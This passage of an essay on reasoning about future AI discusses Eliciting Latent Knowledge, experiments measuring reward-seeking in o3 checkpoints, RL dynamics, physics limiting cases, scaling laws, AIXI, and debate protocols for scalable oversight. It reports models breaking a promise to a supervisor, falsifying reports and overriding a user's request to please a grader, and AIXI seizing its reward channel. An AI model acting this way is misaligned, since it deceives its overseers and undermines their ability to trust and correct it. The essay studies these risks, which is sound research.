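The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, turned this kind of reasoning into a procedure, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). A "builder" proposes a method for training an AI system, and a "breaker" describes a concrete way it could fail. The failure has to be consistent with what people know about machine learning, but it does not have to be likely. The builder then revises the proposal, and they repeat the process until the breaker cannot think of another failure or the builder cannot think of another revision. Each round takes hours instead of the months an experiment might need, and the future system does not have to exist yet.

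"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses as its main example an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for a person to operate. A network called the predictor takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's cameras will show afterwards. The system searches for actions after which the predicted video shows the diamond in its place. This can go wrong if a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The video still appears to show the diamond, so the system may accept a plan that lets the thief succeed. The predictor may well have represented the theft internally, since it had to predict what the camera would show, but its output is only a video.

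The builder therefore adds a second network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on cases where they are confident of the answer. Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. One finds the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond and translates it into an answer. The other uses the predictor's state to work out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

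The two reporters, the translator and the simulator of human belief, give the same answer when the video accurately shows whether the diamond is there. They disagree only when the diamond is gone but the video shows it in place. The translator then answers no when asked if the diamond is safe, and the simulator answers yes. The video fools people in those cases, so they cannot label them correctly, and the training data contain nothing that favours the translator.

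The builder can try to make training favour a reporter that translates what the predictor knows over one that simulates a person. Experts with AI assistants could label harder cases, but the breaker answers that some tampering will be too subtle even for them, and that the reporter could learn to simulate the experts. The builder could also penalise complicated reporters, in the hope that translation is simpler than simulating a person. But the predictor might use concepts so unlike ours that translating them is more complicated. Penalising slow reporters could fail for a similar reason, because translating from a huge predictor could take longer than modelling one human. ARC offered prizes for further ideas in early 2022 and received nearly 200 proposals, but the problem remained unsolved. ARC's more recent agenda consists largely of concrete technical problems, which its researchers say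 have helped clarify the larger questions.

The example shows that a system can answer every training question correctly without reporting what it knows. Simpler systems have already done well in training without learning what their designers intended. Researchers rewarded one agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of a level, and it learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there. A network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital took them.

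The thought experiment does not establish how likely the bad reporter is. That depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training process to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, and the story contains no information about it. This hardly matters for ARC's purpose, since a method that survives every story would be safe whatever the inductive bias turned out to be, though the breaker may also reject methods that would have worked. A forecast requires more. Steinhardt's rule of thumb is that if an idea comes from one of his three main anchors and he cannot strongly rule it out after an hour's thought, he gives it at least a 30% chance of eventually gaining support from the other two. That probability comes from his own judgement, not from the thought experiment.

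### Would a trained system pursue its reward?

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The grader may be another model or a program that runs tests on code. Developers hope the model will learn to do the task, but it might instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards good work, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned, which is the same ambiguity as with the two reporters.

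The idea that a machine might pursue its reward signal for its own sake is much older than current models. Cotra in 2022 and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in 2023 argued that ordinary training could produce such a system. Alexander Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, argued in 2022 that a model need not adopt reward as its goal. Training strengthens whatever computations led to reward, so a model can acquire habits that earn high scores without having any concept of a score. Both arguments are plausible, and more reasoning without experiments was unlikely to decide between them.

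In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two kinds of model apart. They count a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. They changed those beliefs by training models on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. For example, one copy of a model learns that OpenAI's automatic grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. A second copy learns the reverse. The documents describe what each party wants but not how AI models behave, so neither copy can simply imitate behaviour it has read about. If both copies follow the grader, the first will use double quotation marks and the second will use single ones.

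The team chose this roundabout design for two reasons. When researchers state a grader's preference in the prompt, a model may recognise a test and choose the answer it thinks looks best. Describing one party at a time also failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European Union law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Putting two parties in direct conflict rules out that explanation.

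Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most cases, although the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a single run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training.

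On average across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, against the leadership and against a fictional EU law during that run. Its behavior changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so it had not simply become more responsive to whatever it read. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests, but smaller and partly uncertain on the other two.

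Quotation marks are harmless, so the team repeated the experiment with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and could then finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The percentages show how often it did so:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
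| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise at nearly the same high rate before it read any of the documents, so learning that the grader wanted the task finished changed little. Learning that the grader wanted honesty made the model keep its promise most of the time. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern. Someone who saw only the 9% might have thought the late version was the more honest of the two.

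Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average gap in favour of the grader on one style feature rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

Other evidence supports this. OpenAI researchers had found that explicit reasoning about graders became more common over the same o3 run. Anthropic reported that about 5% of the training episodes it sampled showed internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of the grader without saying so. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader lowered the model's training reward, which suggests that thinking about the grader had helped it score higher.

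These results confirm a limited form of the prediction, that reinforcement learning can make a model put its grader's preferences ahead of its developers'. They come from one training run of one model family, mostly on short tasks, and the late o3 version was not released. The measurement also does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. Only the second fits Steinhardt's story, so these results do not test for deceptive alignment in the full sense.

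### Predictions that did not come true

On 4 December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported a failed attempt to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This is one course project, and Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret, because they needed many attempts to get the invented documents to work. Still, together with the small effect in Kimi K2.5, it suggests that reward-seeking depends on the details of the model and its training. A thought experiment that concludes "a trained system may seek reward" is compatible with a model either showing the effect or not showing it.

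Some older predictions have been less accurate. Early thought experiments usually featured a single AI far more powerful than any other technology of its time. Steinhardt expected many systems with a continuous range of abilities, and so far he has been right: several companies train models of broadly similar strength. A future system could still pull far ahead, but this was the normal case in those thought experiments. He also doubted that the sharp notions of "goal" and "objective" in later thought experiments would fit real networks. The o3 results partly support him, since even the late version sometimes acted against what it believed the grader wanted.

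Deceptive alignment also suggests that larger models should fail more often when conditions differ from those in training. Steinhardt acknowledged in 2022 that the evidence showed the opposite trend. He thought the trend might reverse in more capable models, especially on tasks with many possible outputs, such as writing code.

In popular versions of the paperclip story, the machine causes disaster by taking its instructions too literally. Present language models usually understand what people mean. But more careful writers have always said that the machine would understand perfectly well and not care, and a model's good comprehension is no evidence against that. Højmark and colleagues report an example close to this more careful version. One o3 checkpoint received a request for an odd number and a note that the grader rewarded even ones. In its reasoning, the model explicitly set the request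 aside to satisfy the grader.

Thought experiments therefore seem better at identifying a kind of failure than at predicting how it will happen, how often, or in which systems. Steinhardt claimed roughly this, and engineers need the details that thought experiments get wrong.

### Measuring what training favours

Bekenstein could reach a definite conclusion about black holes because he started from two well-tested laws that seemed to conflict. The AI arguments have no comparable premises. Each depends on a guess about what training favours, either that a simulator of human belief is easier to learn than a translator or that attention to the grader is rewarded. If the guess is wrong, the scenario is still coherent but does not happen.

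Researchers have begun to replace these guesses with measured regularities, borrowing from the mathematics of evolution. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task several times, and training strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an equation for how a behaviour spreads under such training. Let *p* be the share of attempts that show the behaviour and *L* its log-odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. Then

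d*L*/d*t* ≈ 2*kgp*(1 − *p*),

where *g* measures how much better the behaviour scores than the alternatives and *k* is a constant of the training setup. The factor 2*p*(1 − *p*) is the probability that one of two random attempts shows the behaviour and the other does not, and only then can the grader's scores favour one over the other. At *p* = 1/2 it equals 0.5, and at *p* = 0.01 it is about 0.02, so a rare behaviour spreads some 25 times more slowly at first. A related equation for the reward itself, with its constant fitted on a single run, predicted the gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

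A behaviour can also spread without being rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simple simulation that rewards actions only for their quality, but in which a trait happens to accompany quality. The trait becomes more common. It becomes rarer if it tends to accompany poor actions, and it cannot spread if no action shows it to begin with. Training might spread an unwanted disposition in the same way, even if the grader never rewarded it.

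Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework. It divides the change in how common a trait is among the training pressures that cause it. The team checked it on several models and training setups.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study reward-seeking, and hypothesizes that more varied training makes it more likely to emerge. Suppose a model trains in a hundred environments, each with its own trick for scoring well. Training strengthens each trick in only one environment, but it can strengthen the habit of working out what the grader rewards in all hundred. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if training is diverse enough. The boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't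 is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. This claim is more useful than "a system may come to seek reward" because experimenters could test it by varying the diversity of training, and might find that the boundary is somewhere else or does not exist.

To apply any of these equations, a researcher has to know how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning begins and how much the grader favours it. The Beam developers could measure both in a model they already had, but researchers still have to guess them for a superintelligence.

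## Recovering known physics as a limiting case

Researchers often have excellent measurements from a regime neighbouring the one they cannot observe, and a theory of the unobserved regime must also fit those measurements. Physicists usually check this with a limiting case. They work out what the new theory predicts as some quantity, such as speed or distance, becomes very large or very small, and compare the result with a theory they already trust.

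Crowther (2017), in *Inter-theory Relations in Quantum Gravity*, states the general rule that any two theories successful in the same domain must approximately agree there. It is often called the correspondence principle, after a proposal by Niels Bohr, although Bohr meant something different. The rule is close to a tautology, since two theories that both give the right answers cannot disagree much. It is still useful, because if the new equations turn into the old ones, nobody has to recalculate every old experiment. Deciding when the match is good enough takes judgement.

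### Relativity at low speed

In special relativity, an object of mass *m* and speed *v* has the momentum

*p* = *mv*/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

When *v* is much smaller than *c*, this expands into a series:

*p* = *mv* [1 + ½(*v*/*c*)² + ⅜(*v*/*c*)⁴ + …].

The first term is Newton's formula, and the second is the leading correction. The Earth moves around the Sun at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so the correction to its momentum is five parts in a billion. At half the speed of light, Newton's formula with the first correction gives 1.125 *mv*, while the exact value is 1.155 *mv*. At nine tenths of the speed of light, it gives 1.4 *mv*, while the exact value is 2.3 *mv*. The series therefore also shows where the old theory stops being reliable.

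A new theory rarely yields the old one exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* gives the example of Galileo's law that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate. Newton's theory contradicts this law because it implies that gravity weakens with height. It also explains why the law works so well, since gravity weakens by only about three parts in 100,000 over a hundred metres.

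### What a theory of quantum gravity has to recover

The main constraint on theories of quantum gravity is agreement with general relativity, and Crowther describes mixed progress towards it. One promising result is that string theory's equations are consistent only if the spacetime around the string obeys a condition that becomes Einstein's equations at large distances. Loop quantum gravity and causal set theory have more trouble. Their inventors started from ordinary spacetimes and worked out what the underlying structures might be. But the theories also allow many structures that resemble no spacetime, and theorists are still looking for laws that would pick out the right ones.

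Any new theory has to recover general relativity, gravity-free quantum theory, and the successful calculations that combine the two. Wallace (2021) points out in *Quantum Gravity at Low Energies* that astronomers routinely use both theories on the same object. A white dwarf, the remnant of a star like the Sun, resists its own gravity because no two of its electrons can occupy the same quantum state. Physicists calculate its structure by using the average properties of the quantum matter as the source of gravity, and the results fit observations.

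Most physicists expect a theory of quantum gravity to recover still more, including radiation from black holes, which nobody has observed. Wallace considers this a sensible strategy, because the parts of low-energy quantum gravity that observations support are too fragmentary to give theorists much guidance. But it means that some of what physicists call "known physics" is extrapolation.

### Unknown physics in a few numbers

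Engineers designed steel bridges before anyone knew how atoms are arranged in steel. They used an effective theory, in which a few measured numbers, such as the stiffness of the metal, summarized everything about the atoms that mattered to a bridge.

Donoghue and Holstein (2015), in *Low Energy Theorems of Quantum Gravity from Effective Field Theory*, explain why the same approach works for quantum fields. By the uncertainty principle, very energetic processes occur over very short distances. They look like interactions at a single point in low-energy experiments, so physicists can write down every point interaction that the symmetries allow and give each an adjustable strength. For gravity, the leading term is general relativity. The next terms contain the square of the curvature, and their effects are smaller by a factor of roughly (*E*/*E*ₚ)², where *E* is the energy of the process and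 *E*ₚ is the Planck energy. At the Large Hadron Collider, this factor is about 10⁻³⁰.

Pions provide a test because physicists know the deeper theory, QCD. The effective theory leaves out quarks and uses only the pions and their symmetries. One number that describes the scattering of slow pions comes out as 0.16 in the simplest calculation and 0.20 with the next corrections. The measured value is 0.220 ± 0.005.

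### The quantum correction to Newton's law

The same method gives a prediction for gravity. Bjerrum-Bohr, Donoghue and Holstein (2003), in *Quantum Gravitational Corrections to the Nonrelativistic Scattering Potential of Two Masses*, calculated the potential energy of two masses a distance *r* apart:

*V*(*r*) = −(*Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*) [1 + 3*G*(*m*₁ + *m*₂)/(*rc*²) + (41/10π) *G*ħ/(*r*²*c*³)].

The second term in the brackets comes from classical relativity, and the third, which contains ħ, is the quantum correction.

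Physicists can calculate this without a full theory of quantum gravity because the known and unknown parts of the amplitude depend differently on *q*, the momentum that passes between the masses. The unknown point interactions contribute whole-number powers of *q*². When physicists convert these into a potential, they get forces that act only when the masses are in the same place. Gravitons have no mass and can travel any distance, and the exchange of two of them contributes a term with the logarithm of *q*², which no series of whole-number powers can reproduce. This term becomes a potential proportional to 1/*r*³, and the unknown numbers do not affect it.

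At a distance of one femtometre, about the size of a proton, *G*ħ/(*r*²*c*³) is 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁰. *Effective Field Theory of Gravity* (2007) gives the same value. Multiplying by 41/(10π), or about 1.3, gives a relative correction of 3.4 × 10⁻⁴⁰. Gravity between two protons is about 10³⁶ times weaker than their electric repulsion, so nobody expects to measure this correction.

Theorists had no measurement to check their results against, so they had to find their mistakes by recalculating. The first published value contained an algebraic error, several later ones disagreed, and the result from Bjerrum-Bohr and colleagues matched none of them. The coefficient also depends on which light particles exist. Photons and other massless fields add their own logarithms, and *Precision gravity constraints on large dark sectors* (2025) applies the same reasoning to undiscovered particles.

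However, all theories that have the same light particles, reduce to general relativity at low energy, and obey ordinary quantum field theory there must give the same correction. This makes the prediction reliable, but also means that measuring the correction would reveal almost nothing about the full theory. The strengths of the point interactions do differ between theories, but their effects shrink fastest.

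An effective theory can show where it will fail. The early theory of the weak nuclear force treated four particles as meeting at a point, and above about 100 GeV its probabilities no longer added up to one. Physicists later found the W and Z particles, which carry the force, at 80 and 91 GeV. They had known from the theory's failure roughly where to look, but not what they would find. The effective theory of gravity similarly predicts its own failure at the Planck energy.

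Some physicists doubt that the low-energy calculation is as reliable as it seems. In *The Infra-Red Road to Quantum Gravity*, Tajik, Desrochers and Stamp (2025) argue that gravity may make quantum mechanics break down for large objects, however low the energy. The proposed experiments on superposed masses could test this. Until they are done, the calculation applies quantum theory to gravity in a regime where there is little direct evidence that it holds.

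### Where limits mislead

In a singular limit, the behaviour at the limit differs in kind from the behaviour close to it. The equation ε*x*² + *x* − 9 = 0 is an example. Its solutions are about 8.3 and −108 for ε = 0.01, and about 8.99 and −10,009 for ε = 0.0001. As ε shrinks towards zero, the first solution approaches 9 and the second becomes an ever larger negative number. At ε = 0 the equation is just *x* = 9, so someone who studied only the limit would not know that the second solution existed.

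*Singular Limits* (Berry, 2002) gives a physical example. When two equal flashlights shine on the same patch of wall, we expect it to be twice as bright as with one. In the wave theory of light, the beams interfere and form stripes whose brightness varies between zero and four times that of one flashlight. Shorter wavelengths make the stripes narrower but do not change this range, so the brightness never settles at twice that of one. Recovering the everyday answer requires averaging over the stripes. Two facts that the short-wavelength limit does not contain justify this average: eyes cannot resolve such fine stripes, and the light from two separate flashlights fluctuates too fast for the pattern to stay still.

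Some philosophers have concluded that singular limits prevent a new theory from recovering an old one. *'Formal' vs. 'Empirical' Approaches to Quantum-Classical Reduction* (2015) argues that this follows only if the recovery needs that particular limit to be smooth, and *Less is Different* (2011) denies that such limits are physically real. This seems right for the flashlights, because real light has a wavelength of about half a micrometre, and the wave theory explains what people see at that wavelength.

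Phase transitions are a more serious problem for anyone who extrapolates. Liquid helium in a slowly turning bucket turns with the bucket, as water would, at 4 kelvin, at 3 and at 2.2. At about 2.17 kelvin it starts to become a superfluid, and on further cooling it comes to rest while the bucket keeps turning. Someone extrapolating from the higher temperatures would have predicted that the helium would still be turning at 1 kelvin. Even very careful measurements of the rotation above the transition would not have revealed the change. Measurements of heat capacity would have given some warning, because it climbs steeply in the last few tenths of a degree above the transition.

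An effective theory depends on a known separation of scales. The unknown processes must happen at distances far shorter, or energies far higher, than those of the experiment, and physicists must know roughly how large the gap is and that nothing important lies inside it. Many materials have no such gap at their transition points. As Berry explains, fluctuations there occur at every length scale, from a few atoms to the whole sample, so physicists cannot average away the small ones and study the large ones separately.

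### Scaling laws and uneven abilities

AI developers have an extrapolation that looks a little like an effective theory. It concerns prediction loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next token, or fragment of text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

*L* = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. Ten times as many parameters shrink the middle term by a factor of about 2.2. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. (Some theorists study agents with unlimited resources directly.) Such formulas can extrapolate a long way. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

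The resemblance to physics is limited, because nobody has derived these exponents from an established theory of learning. They come from fitting a curve, whereas the power of *E*/*E*ₚ in gravity follows from the structure of the theory. The fitted formula also gives a loss for a model of any size, even where it no longer holds, without producing anything like the impossible probabilities that showed physicists that their theory of the weak force would fail.

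Loss is also a poor guide to particular abilities. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that performance on specific tasks scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setup could completely change the trend. In the tests by Hägele and colleagues, the way coherence changed with model size also depended on how hard the questions were.

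Arithmetic explains part of this unevenness. If a task takes twenty steps and every step must be right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task in about 1% of its attempts. At 95% per step it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. Steady improvement on the steps therefore looks like a sudden jump on the task, which a forecaster who measured the steps might have predicted.

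Averaging over many tasks can restore a smooth trend. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2025 that the length of software tasks that leading models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The trend is useful for planning, but because it is an average, no one could have used it to predict that AI systems would get so much further in mathematics than in open-ended work.

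This averaging is a problem for safety because it can hide a change in a rare but important decision. Suppose one token in a million decides whether a model does something disastrous, and training raises the probability of the disastrous choice from 1% to 99%. Even if the training text rewarded that change, the average loss would fall by less than five millionths, which is too little to notice on a scaling curve. An engineer can ignore the atoms in a steel beam because their details barely affect the bridge, but a rare decision by an AI system can matter more than everything else it does, even though it barely affects the loss.

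So scaling laws support forecasts of the next model's loss far better than they support claims about what a superintelligence would do. Better forecasts of abilities would need a quantity that, like helium's heat capacity, starts to change before the behaviour does. Neel Nanda and colleagues found one in 2023, in a small network that, like the ones Steinhardt described, memorised its training sums long before it suddenly began to solve new ones. The machinery for the general solution had been growing gradually inside the network well before the jump. But they knew what to measure only because they had first worked out how the finished network did the sums.

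## Reasoning about AI with unlimited resources

Scaling laws extrapolate from existing models to larger ones. Some theorists instead suppose that computing power is unlimited, ask how a machine could then solve a problem, and only afterwards look for a version that would run on a real computer. They call this unbounded analysis.

Chess is the standard example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a touring automaton that supposedly played chess. He correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside, but he also claimed to prove that no machine could play chess. He argued that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the last, whereas a chess position does not determine the next move.

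In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a machine that would play chess perfectly. It would list every legal move and every reply, continue to the end of every possible game, and then work backwards from the results. Shannon estimated that there were about 10¹²⁰ variations and that the machine would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. He therefore turned to a scheme that needed less computation, which looks a few moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches. IBM's Deep Blue used a descendant of this scheme to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. By then computers were faster and researchers had developed several new ideas, such as a way to skip moves that a known reply already refutes.

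Nobody could run Shannon's perfect chess player, but it cleared up Poe's confusion about what playing chess involves. Alignment theorists also imagine unlimited resources when choosing which problems to work on. Computing power and data keep getting cheaper, so johnswentworth (2020), in *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, recommends looking for the problems that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. One reader objected that some failures appear only in the limit. johnswentworth replied that removing a constraint can never make a problem harder, because any solution that works with limited resources is still available with unlimited ones, so if one ideal algorithm fails, designers can choose another.

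The reply is correct, but its logic applies only to impossibility results. A problem that can't be solved with unlimited resources can't be solved with limited ones either, but a solution that needs unlimited resources may have no version that works with limited resources.

### AIXI, an ideal agent

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published a complete definition of an ideal agent, which he called AIXI. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a numerical reward. It chooses its actions to maximize the total reward it expects up to some final step. It is not told what world it is in, so it considers every computer program that could be producing its percepts. It discards programs that conflict with its past percepts and gives each of the others a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. If only two programs remained,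 of 10 and 12 bits, the shorter would have four times the weight of the longer, and therefore a probability of 80%.

Let ξ(*e* | *h*, *a*) be the resulting probability of the percept *e* after the history *h* and the action *a*. The reward that AIXI expects from then on is

*V*(*h*) = maxₐ Σₑ ξ(*e* | *h*, *a*) [*r* + *V*(*hae*)],

where *r* is the reward in *e*, and *hae* is the history with the new action and percept added. After the final step *V* is zero. AIXI always takes the action that gives the maximum. This is much like Shannon's exhaustive search, with an unknown world in place of the opponent. No computer can carry it out exactly, even with unlimited time, because no general method can determine which programs will eventually produce a given output.

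The definition of AIXI made an old worry about AI precise. AIXI maximises the reward that arrives at its input, and its equation contains nothing about what its designers meant the reward to represent. If AIXI could seize the device that sends the reward, its best plan would usually be to seize it and keep everyone else away. More computing power would not prevent this, since AIXI's computing power is already unlimited.

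AIXI is also separate from its environment. It exchanges actions and percepts with the environment, but none of the programs it considers as models of it contains AIXI, because they are computable and AIXI is not. It therefore cannot properly represent the possibility that dropping an anvil on its own hardware would end its calculations. A theorist could add a term to the equation for the value of all the agent's effects on itself, but unless someone can say how to calculate it, the term only labels the unsolved problem. Proponents of unbounded analysis warn against such terms, and they regard a paper that was very easy to write as a sign of one.

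AIXI's other defect comes from its weights, which depend on the length of programs and therefore on the programming language. Hutter's definition allows any language that can express every program. The choice matters little for pure prediction in the long run, because the data eventually outweigh it. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that it can matter forever for an agent. They constructed languages in which a very short program describes a world that gives the agent no further reward if it ever departs from some fixed policy, such as doing nothing.

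Suppose this program has a probability of 99%, doing nothing earns 0.1 per step, and no action can earn more than 1. Any other action then has an expected reward of at most 0.01 per step, so AIXI does nothing. As long as it does nothing, the threatening world looks the same as the others, and AIXI never gets evidence against the threat.

### Approving a smarter successor

A machine that designs its own replacement has to decide whether to trust it. In the tiling-agents problem, theorists try to specify an agent that would build a successor with the same goals, which would build another, like tiles repeating across a floor. An agent with unlimited computing power could check everything its successor will do by simulating it exactly, but each agent would then have to be larger than its successor, so the line could only get weaker. Assuming exact simulation removes the difficulty that made the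 problem worth studying. Proponents of unbounded analysis consider this the method's other main pitfall, and their remedy is to make whatever the solution left out an explicit requirement.

Vingean reflection, named after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, is the requirement that a designer approve a smarter successor on general grounds, because the designer cannot predict exactly what it will do. Anyone who could predict every move of a stronger chess player could play just as well as that player. Deep Blue's engineers could expect it to play well without knowing which moves it would make.

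In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied how an agent that acts only on mathematical proof could approve a successor. Suppose that both use the proof system *T*, and that the successor does whatever *T* proves to be safe. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove in *T* that anything *T* proves safe really is safe. It can't, because by Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, *T* can prove "if *T* proves *X*, then *X* is true" only for statements *X* that it can already prove. The agent can still trust a successor with a weaker proof system, but then the systems get weaker with every generation.

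Later work replaced proof with probability. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns to treat its own future estimates as reliable. It is computable but far too slow to use, and nobody has turned it into a full design for an agent that tiles.

### Debate before a weaker judge

The people supervising a superintelligence would be in much the same position as the designer, since they would have to approve answers they could not have produced. Scalable oversight refers to methods by which weaker judges supervise stronger systems. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one such method, debate, in 2018. One AI system defends an answer and another attacks it. A human judge picks the winner, and training rewards it.

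*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large software change. The attacker claims that one function returns a wrong value. The defender traces the function step by step, and the attacker challenges one step, a call to a library. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the attacker replies that the software uses a different version. The judge now only has to check the version number.

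Complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory problems require, gives a measure of how much this could help. The judge is a computer that must finish in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A single untrusted adviser can convince such a judge of anything that has a short, checkable proof. To show that a number is not prime, for example, the adviser names a factor. With two advisers who have unlimited computing power and argue opposite sides, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In each of these problems, the side with the right answer has a good reply to anything the other side might say. If each debater chooses between two statements at every turn, there are about a million possible debates of 20 turns,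 and the judge has to hear only one.

The judge can decide a debate by reading only a small part of it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a computation made up of simple logical operations called gates. Alice writes down the result of every gate, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. With about a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to identify the gate Bob chose and three more for its inputs and output. For any problem that debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only as the logarithm of the problem's size.

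### Arguments that nobody can refute

These proofs assume that Bob can find Alice's mistake wherever she hides it. That assumption failed in experiments with people, which Irving described in a June 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had pairs of people debate physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. She and her colleagues fixed several flaws in the rules, but then debaters began to win with long, complicated arguments that were false somewhere, although neither side knew where. If the honest debater said that there must be a mistake, the other could ask where it was. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

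Prime numbers provide a clean example. Suppose *x* is the product of two huge primes, and Alice claims that *x* is itself prime. A fast test shows that she is wrong, but no known method finds the factors of such a number in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Alice divides the numbers up to the square root of *x* into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these ten claims is false, but Bob can only guess which. If he guesses right, she divides that range into ten more. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so someone may still find a fast method, but the physics debates went wrong for reasons that did not depend on factoring.

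In the prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one she thinks he has misjudged and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, her reward is proportional to his error.

In the prime-number case, Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice does not know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a true subclaim, and Bob's estimate for it will be off by only a tenth. If she repeats the trick in the next round, he will probably be off by a hundredth. She therefore earns almost nothing from an argument whose flaw neither of them can find.

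The drawback is that Bob can also defeat some correct arguments. Only stable arguments are protected from this. The number ρ measures stability. If the probability of each subclaim changes by at most ε, the probability of the conclusion changes by at most ρ × ε. If a conclusion needs all of its 99 subclaims to be true, a 1% chance of error in each could make the conclusion 99% likely to fail, so ρ is 99. If the conclusion needs only a majority and two thirds of the subclaims are true, ρ is about 4. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which is safe but not useful.

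Bob's work also grows quickly with the number of subclaims per round. It contains a factor of about 500 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. Proofs about debate can also be wrong. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper failed because of its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are now co-authors.

### A better protocol and its limit

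In October 2026 the same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's example, an AI system claims that most of 99 published papers support a certain assumption. Alice says that 66 of them do. If fewer than 50 do, at least 17 of those 66 statements are false. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has about a one in four chance of catching a false one, without needing to know which are false. If Alice had said that exactly 50 papers support the assumption, a single false statement could decide the matter, and Bob would have only a one in 50 chance of catching it. The rules let him point out that her argument is too sensitive, and then she loses immediately.

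The debate continues in the same way on the subclaim that Bob picked, until it reaches one that a person can judge directly. Over *d* rounds, the chance of catching a false answer is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, this is about one in a thousand, so about 4,700 repetitions would catch a false answer 99% of the time. Checking every subclaim instead, with 99 at each step, would take 9.5 billion judgements.

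In this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every question. In prover-estimator debate, the guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask humans questions and receive their answers, because the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to ρᵈ. Protocols in other parts of complexity theory avoid such limits by examining how the judge's answers are computed, but doing this with a human judge would require something like reading the program behind the person's judgement.

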